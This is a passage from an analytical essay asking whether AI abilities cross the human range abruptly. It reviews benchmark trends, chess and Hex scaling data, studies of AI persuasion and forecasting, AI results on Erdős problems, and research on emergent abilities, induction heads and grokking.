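The index rose by 12 points between the first model and the last. If the formula holds, a rise from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI-3 corresponds to about 9 index points, or eight months of progress at the current pace, during which effective compute grows by roughly 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude. Benchmarks usually take about one order of magnitude to go from 10% to 90%, according to the forum post on intelligence and the logarithm of compute, so ARC-AGI-3 scores seem to rise at a typical rate or slightly faster. This estimate is rough. Sol and Opus 5 differ by only half an index point, yet one scored almost four times as high as the other, so something besides general ability affects the result. ARC Prize also reworded its standard instructions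 around June to encourage models to keep notes.

Astra's overall score was close to the existing trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before Astra's release, gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of the trend. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can move scores by a few points, so even this small lead may not be real.

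Another specialised test does show a large gain. *Think Fast* studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that their time horizon under this condition could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many steps in sequence, but it solved so much of the test that the estimate is imprecise.

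The simplest reading is that Astra improved sharply at a few things and about as much as expected at most others. A general leap also might not show up in a broad index if models already score close to 100% on many of its benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores are well correlated even across domains, so a leap in general ability should have raised many scores together.

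ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about what happens above the human range. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the median person is in the middle of that range. The score is also capped at 100%, so it has to flatten as models approach the cap.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 someone wrote on social media that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts the village idiot next to Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that this distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the question.

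Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years. That is short next to the history of AI, but the crossing was not complete in 2025, since no system was yet an Einstein. If AI reached the village idiot in 2024 and reaches Einstein in 2034, the crossing will have taken 12% of the time since 1950. Measuring in years also favours the diagram here, for the same reason that it counted against the diagram in chess. Five years at the recent pace is 5 to 7.5 OOMs of effective compute, or 6 to 9 SD at Greenblatt's rate, so a crossing can be quick in years even if the human range is wide in effective compute.

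Yudkowsky's admission puzzled some readers, who had always thought the diagram was about the vast space above Einstein. On that reading, nothing language models have done is evidence for or against it. One critic accepted this and withdrew his complaint, but Yudkowsky told him the complaint had been right. Yudkowsky had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he had not changed his mind about the space above Einstein. In terms of the three claims, he gave up some of the support for a fast crossing and kept B.

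Others remembered a much stronger prediction. In a debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that foom would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A former colleague recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. By that standard, five years is much too slow. Defenders replied that it was too early to judge. They said the best language models could barely reason until late 2024, and that two systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the next eight months.

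### Do language models test the diagram?

Another defence is that language models are the wrong kind of AI for the test. Developers first train them to imitate human text, which takes a network from random output to a roughly human level within months because the internet is full of ordinary people's writing. Examples of brilliant people thinking are much scarcer, so further improvement depends on slow human research. On this account, the models' slow progress through the human range is due to a shortage of data, and is little evidence of the distance between a dull mind and a brilliant one.

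A related suggestion is that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves far more from 1,000 games of chess than a program does, but a program can play millions. If extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, systems that rely on knowledge will take longer to cross the human range. Critics answered that developers have had little reason to make game programs learn from few examples, since the programs can easily generate more games. They also doubted that intelligence is separate from knowledge of how to solve problems.

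If imitation were the main limit on progress, progress should have slowed as models approached the level of the best people. Instead, the broad index rose faster. A defender of the imitation explanation can reply that reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't depend on human examples, which would explain why the acceleration was in mathematics and programming. That is plausible, but it also means that the models of 2025 and 2026 no longer learn only by imitation, which makes it harder to exclude them from the test.

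Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, even though Deep Blue did not learn to play by imitating a large collection of human text. AlphaGo Zero did not imitate humans either, but it went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to better than the best in only about 25 hours. The decades were the time researchers needed to find a good design, while the 25 hours were the time one design needed to learn. The diagram's defenders can cite AlphaGo Zero's fast climb, but that climb followed nearly 50 years of work on Go programs.

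A future AI with a design closer to whatever makes people intelligent could still cross the human range very quickly. But if neither language models nor game programs count as evidence, nothing in the history of AI supports the diagram either.

### Uneven abilities

Describing a system as "village-idiot level" assumes that it has one level of ability across all tasks. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, but the same model scored 7.8% on games that people can work out by playing. No person has ever had this combination of abilities, so averaging the two results could misleadingly suggest that Sol is like an average person.

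A simplified example shows how such a profile can keep an average in the human range for years. Suppose a system has ten equally important skills, all starting 10 SD below the average person. Developers improve one skill at a time, and each takes two years to rise to 10 SD above the average person. If the human range runs from 3 SD below the average person to 3 SD above, each skill crosses it in about seven months. The average of the ten skills rises by only 1 SD a year, so it stays in the human range for six years. For most of that time, none of the skills is within the range.

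Real abilities overlap more than this, but some evidence suggests that language models are uneven in the same way. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it should succeed roughly half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

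This is consistent with the correlation between benchmarks, which means that a model that beats other models at programming usually beats them at mathematics too. All its skills could improve together from very different starting points, some far above human level and some far below it.

A system's average performance is also a weak guide to when it can replace a person. If a job consists of 20 tasks and a system does 19 of them better than anyone but cannot do the last, its average is high but the employer still needs a person. When the system learns the last task, its usefulness may jump even though its average barely changes. A sudden change in employment would therefore be poor evidence for a threshold in ability.

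Uneven abilities can explain much of why language models seem to have stayed near the human level, but they can't explain every case. Chess is a single game with a single rating, and programs spent 49 years in the human range. Chess skill can be divided into calculating moves, which computers did well early, and judging positions, which they did badly for a long time, but dividing skills finely enough will make almost any slow crossing look like a series of fast ones.

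## What happens in tasks where AI already exceeds the best people

Machines have been better than any person at chess since about 2006 and at Go since 2017. The ratings of the best chess programs, plotted by year, show no sudden rise just above the human level. But claim C is about scale, so a better test compares playing strength with computation.

### Strength and computation in board games

The cleanest measurements come from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learns by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play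 about 700 million games. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so the Elo scale has a known maximum, which is unusual.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation follows a curve of the same shape. It is flat at first, while the networks play no better than at random. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, or 150 points per doubling, and flattens again at perfect play. While the curve is climbing, a network with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of their games. Perfect play requires seven times as much computation with each step up in board size, but the slope of the climb stays the same.

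Jones had wondered whether the curve would show "spikes" where a network suddenly learned some key insight, but found none. The best human player is somewhere between random and perfect play, so the curve must also pass through that level, and it shows no visible change there. However, 9×9 is a small board for Hex, and a strong player may be close to perfect on it, which would leave little room for a transition above the human range. The smooth curve also describes only the best networks at each level of computation. Any single training run follows an S-shaped curve with a steep middle, much like AlphaGo Zero's rapid climb past the best Go players.

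A very simple model gives nearly the same slope. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with computation $C_1$ then beats one with $C_2$ with probability

$$P = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

A player with twice its opponent's computation has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, a gain of 120 Elo points, whether the players are weak or strong. Jones suggests that a Hex player might have a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, but admits that the match between this model and the results could be a coincidence. If the model is right, a player improves by doing more of the same thing, and its play doesn't change in kind at any level.

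Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, they found that playing strength grows as a power of computation, where a player with twice its opponent's strength wins twice as often as it loses. Elo therefore again rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation. The exponents for the two games were almost identical, although Pentago offers many more moves per turn.

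Chess provides data over a longer range of ability above the human champion. Most of these data concern computation during play, measured by the number of positions a program examines before each move. This search can partly replace training. In Hex, Jones found that a program with ten times as much training needs about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. *Stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, reports how much stronger Stockfish gets each time it examines twice as many positions.

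| Positions examined per move | Elo gain | Drawn games |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 | 111 | 1.7% |
| 400 to 800 | 188 | 2.0% |
| 800 to 1,600 | 404 | 3.0% |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 356 | 9.6% |
| 3,200 to 6,400 | 302 | 17.0% |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 272 | 20.5% |
| 12,800 to 25,600 | 231 | 23.6% |
| 25,600 to 51,200 | 201 | 30.7% |

Another set of tests, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, indicates where people are on this scale. Stockfish needs fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to beat a top human player. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests may have used different versions of the program. But chess does seem to have a fairly abrupt rise at around the level of a club player, where the gain per doubling goes from 188 to 404 points. After that, the gain shrinks steadily up to the champion's level, and the second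 set of tests shows it continuing to shrink beyond that level.

### Draws and perfect play

The gains become very small with much more computation. rebel13.nl's *Time odds matches* compared copies of Stockfish 14 with different amounts of time. Going from one second to two added 37 Elo points, and the next three doublings added 35, 15 and 27.

These figures understate the improvement because most of the games were draws. Stockfish with 16 seconds scored 53.4% against a copy with 8 seconds, a gap of only 24 Elo points. But 89.2% of those games were draws, so the copy with more time won about 8.8% and lost 2.0%, or more than four wins for every loss. In a game without draws, the same ratio of wins to losses would mean a gap of nearly 260 points.

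A contributor to the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* found that the gains still shrink when draws are left out, but much less. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos found that the ratio of wins to losses also seems to fall as programs search more positions.

Perfect play probably explains the rest. A commenter in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out that more computation can't much help a program that already finds the best move nearly every time. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos guessed that a program rated about 3,700 to 3,800 would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from doubling the time control. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about such limits.

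So we can't learn from chess what a mind far more capable than Stockfish would be like, because it would still draw most of its games against Stockfish and be rated only slightly higher. But no transition appeared between the best human rating, around 2,850, and the ratings of about 3,600 where draws become so common, though one could easily have shown up in those 750 or so points.

### How much room other tasks leave

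In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is unusual in leaving so much room above the best people. They think some important tasks involve so much unavoidable uncertainty that trained people are already near the limit of possible performance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, claim B is false for these tasks and claim C cannot be true.

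Forecasting shows how such a limit works. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the forecaster's skill. Suppose the true probability is 70%. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster has 0.21. An AI system, however capable, can therefore beat the person who said 60% by at most 0.01.

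But "true probability" depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen private polls might know that the same candidate has a 95% chance of winning, which lowers the unavoidable part of the score from 0.21 to less than 0.05. An AI system that reads far more than any person could lower it similarly. The formula therefore shows that a limit exists for any given body of information, but not that people are near it.

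In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around late 2026. Those scores put AI inside the human range and are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they are too old to show whether it holds for the models of 2026. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their essay, says both of their predictions are false or soon will be.

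### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is newer and much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with that group.

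| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The best person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's.

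Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It had been sending 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

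This is good evidence for B in this kind of persuasion, and some evidence against a change in kind. People and AI systems lie on roughly the same line, with the AI further along it because it writes more and faster. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. If the line continued, tripling the claims again would add another 4 points, but reading speed would eventually limit the gain.

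In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

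Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests, and that giving away a few pence barely counts as doing so. The debaters also had no AI help during the conversations, and a person who could send an AI's messages would presumably have tied with it. So the experiments don't quite refute their prediction, but they do refute the broader idea behind it, that skilled people are close to the limit of how persuasive text can be.

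### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a better place than chess to look for a transition far above the human range. It has no equivalent of perfect play, because every solved problem leads to others.

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left over a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI on 68 conjectures, almost all of them his, that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them so that a person who solved any of them could publish the result in a high-level journal. Each system had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

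GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, or about 11 times as much for two and a half times as many solutions.

The oldest problem, one of the extra three, dates from 1931, when Erdős considered sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of $n$ numbers, the largest can't fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best construction before 2026 got it down to 22% of $2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes if the set is large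 enough. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, many mathematicians have called AI's results on Erdős problems a "phase transition" in its mathematical ability. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. By October, OpenAI was claiming results on hundreds of open problems.

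But the evidence doesn't show a phase transition in the sense of claim C. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the scale of the models, so nobody outside the company can plot ability against it. Each problem also counts only as solved or unsolved, so steady progress can look sudden when many problems are of similar difficulty. The contrast between two solutions and none is weak evidence of a jump, because a model with a 1 in 68 chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about 37% of the time. The other models may therefore have had the same ability to a smaller degree.

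### How much of the October release is verified

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. On average, a result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in this release.

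Parts of the release are still unchecked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some to have errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

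A Lean proof settles whether the argument is valid. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI results.

So the number of correct results is uncertain, but only an enormous number of errors would bring it down to what AI had achieved a year earlier. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Bloom corrected him. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom hadn't known about.

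### What nobody has done and what nobody could do

A problem can be open even if people are able to solve it. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. He chose the 68 problems to avoid such cases, but accepts that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions.

Mathematicians have followed the best AI proofs and built on them. People substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. While trying to understand Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. This suggests that the AI proofs are very good mathematics of a kind that people also do,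 and perhaps would have done eventually.

Some of the October manuscripts are harder to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Bad writing is enough to explain that. An argument that experts couldn't follow even when it was explained as well as possible would be better evidence of a change in kind, but nobody seems to have reported one.

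Other AI systems have passed the human record by small margins. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the remaining 8. In some of the 36, the best known result may already have been the best possible.

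What people can do also depends on how much time they have. Astra refuted one of the 68 conjectures in all six of its attempts, once in five hours for $47, and probably no mathematician could have done that from scratch in five hours. Under a time limit, AI has already done things in mathematics that no person could, as it has in persuasion. Chess is still the clearer case when time is unlimited, because the world champion would be very unlikely to win a match against Stockfish even with a week for every move.

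## Whether larger language models gain abilities abruptly

Programs for Hex and chess show no abrupt change above the level of the best human players. Most reports of abrupt change in AI concern the emergent abilities of language models.

### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They plotted the scores of several model families against training computation. On many tasks, the score stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it at some scale. They called this a phase transition and argued that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

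| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using written working to add 8-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
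| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The training computation in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, or 4.4 OOMs.

The task in the last row is the best example of an ability gained through scale alone. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, which had a similar design, rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

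The scale at which an ability appears varies between models, however. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. Training models to follow written instructions seemed to make models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but other researchers later got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that better data or methods could lower these thresholds.

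As in the earlier example of three-digit addition, the models tested on MMLU differ too much in training compute to show how suddenly scores rose. Models trained with around $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, and the ones that did much better were trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, developers would take one to two years to achieve an increase of that size.

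### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability $p^{10}$.

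| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per step improves by 30 percentage points and then by 15, but the all-or-nothing score improves by 11 points and then by 49.

A short test makes gains in ability look more abrupt than they are. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100, and would then look unable to do the task.

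Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when they required the whole answer to be right. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, which gave credit only for an exactly matching answer or for ranking the correct option first. Under the second measure, if a model's probability for the right answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice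 answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. If a model tends to get either every step right or every step wrong, its score rises in line with its accuracy per step, without an artificial jump. The distortion therefore depends on the task.

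Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for why models start to get the individual steps right.

A strict score is sometimes the right measure. A bank, for example, needs every digit of a sum to be correct. Suppose people get each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, so they complete 37% of such tasks. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99% and then to 99.9% will complete 0.6%, then 37%, then 90%. To an employer, the model would seem to overtake people suddenly, even though nothing about it had changed abruptly.

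### Jumps that continuous measures don't remove

Some jumps in ability appear on more than one measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability that the models assigned to the correct choice, and the Brier score. On all three, performance stayed flat until the loss on the training text fell below a certain value, and then improved.

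If abilities depend on loss, parameter count matters only because larger models reach a lower loss. In the earlier example of a scaling law, loss starts at 3 and has a floor of 2, and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the gap between loss and the floor. An ability that appears at a loss of 2.2 needs about 200 times as many parameters as the starting model has, and one that appears at 2.1 needs about 2,000 times as many. An ability that required a loss of 1.9 would never appear in that family of models. Models can therefore cross many thresholds while loss falls smoothly.

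The pattern looks more like the magnet in the first section than like freezing water, because performance begins to improve at a definite point but doesn't jump from one value to another. The result is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every threshold.

But it's less clear what the models learned at that point. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject and also how to answer a multiple-choice question. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) cites evidence that the jump comes from learning the format. A model might have been learning law or chemistry long before it could show that knowledge by picking a letter.

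### Identical models with different luck

Zhao and colleagues also found that two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with very different abilities. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

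At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that failed almost completely. As the models got larger, the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of learning a task, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. If a laboratory trains one of each, there is a 64% chance that its results will show a single jump from failure to success. That jump is equally likely to come between the small and medium models or between the medium and large ones, so a second laboratory could repeat the work exactly and find the threshold somewhere else.

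*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one of a network's starting parameters by about one part in ten billion can affect the network as much as redrawing all of them at random.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its largest loss on any digit of the answer, a continuous measure. The copies still separated into two groups, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

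They did find one abrupt change with size. Models with a single layer, however wide, never learned to add numbers longer than those they were trained on, though they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. Highly successful copies appeared suddenly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). This seems to be a true minimum size for the skill. It was well below the size at which most copies succeeded, so anyone who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

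In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of each model's top layers with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the training data was MMLU questions, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reliably reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

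The chance of success depended on both the size of the model and how often the task appeared in training. Zhao and colleagues cite related work by Snell and others, who found that training models directly on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale. A developer could get early warning of an ability by checking whether a little extra training brings it out in a model that doesn't yet show it.

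These results come from tiny networks and partly rebuilt small models, and nobody can afford to train 200 copies of a frontier model to check whether they carry over. If they do, a developer who sees a large model suddenly gain an ability can't tell from that one run whether models need to be that large to learn it or the previous model failed to learn it by chance.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

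The original argument remains unresolved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes these abilities as appearing abruptly, but raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong measure and rises continuously under a finer one. The survey also covers a reverse effect, in which a model's performance collapses when developers shrink it too far by storing its parameters less precisely. Larger models can take more of this compression before they collapse.

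The remaining exceptions are probably fewer than people sometimes suggest. Zhao and colleagues, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, say that 8% of the claimed BIG-Bench cases remain emergent. But the 92% figure is only the share of claimed cases that appeared under the two most common measures. The other 8% appeared under different measures, some of which may also distort the results, so nobody has shown that all of them would still look emergent under a continuous measure.

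Krakauer and colleagues describe another explanation, that larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Both skills improve predictably with size, so many separate "emergent" abilities might result from the same gradual improvement.

Some writers now question whether the debate should be about abruptness. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts don't, and says nobody has established that discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for this. His standard example is wetness, which a single water molecule doesn't have. Havlík believes that people arguing about measures, loss thresholds and prompts overlook that networks acquire abilities through the interaction of many simple parts, as other complex systems do. If so, a language model's grammar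 is emergent even if it improved steadily. This may be a better use of "emergent", but claim C in its abrupt form needs evidence about the shape of the curve, which these definitions don't provide.

As some networks grow, their error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. The error peaks roughly where the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Guth and Ménard report that the statistical pattern of an image network's weights changes in kind at this peak. Krakauer and colleagues, who look for a reorganisation inside the network, find this unpublished work fairly persuasive. The change may be a real transition with size, but it depends on the network's size relative to its training data, so there's no reason for it to occur at any particular level of human ability.

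### Copying circuits

Researchers can describe what happens inside the network during a few abrupt changes. One such change involves induction heads, circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Anna Petrova" and later says "Anna" again, an induction head makes "Petrova" a likely next word.

The circuit has two parts in different layers. The first records, for each word, which word came before it. The second uses this record to find a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. In the example, the current word is "Anna", so the second part copies "Petrova".

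*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. After training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict the next token. The benefit from earlier text, measured in nats (a unit of loss), rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This means that earlier text had raised the probability of the correct next token by a factor of less than 1.2 on average, and now raised it by a factor of about 1.5.

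A simplified model shows why the change is so fast. Each part of the circuit is useless without the other, so the model treats the benefit as the product of their strengths. It also assumes that training improves each part at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If both start at 0.001, where 1 is full strength, they grow exponentially together. After seven doublings, each has a strength of 0.13 and the benefit is still below 2% of its full value. Three more doublings bring it to about 100%. The parts grow steadily throughout, but for most of that time their effect is too small to notice.

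The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of scale in the usual sense. Models of different sizes changed after about the same amount of training and reached about the same level, so making a model ten times larger didn't produce a second jump. The only size threshold was between one layer and two, because the second part of the circuit needs the output of the first. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, so they would pass this transition in the first 1% of training. The experiment does show that two skills that are useful only in combination can appear quickly, which could in principle happen at any level of ability.

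### Delayed generalisation

A second well-studied case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes how Power and colleagues discovered it in small networks learning modular arithmetic. This is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new sums. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly got nearly all the new sums right.

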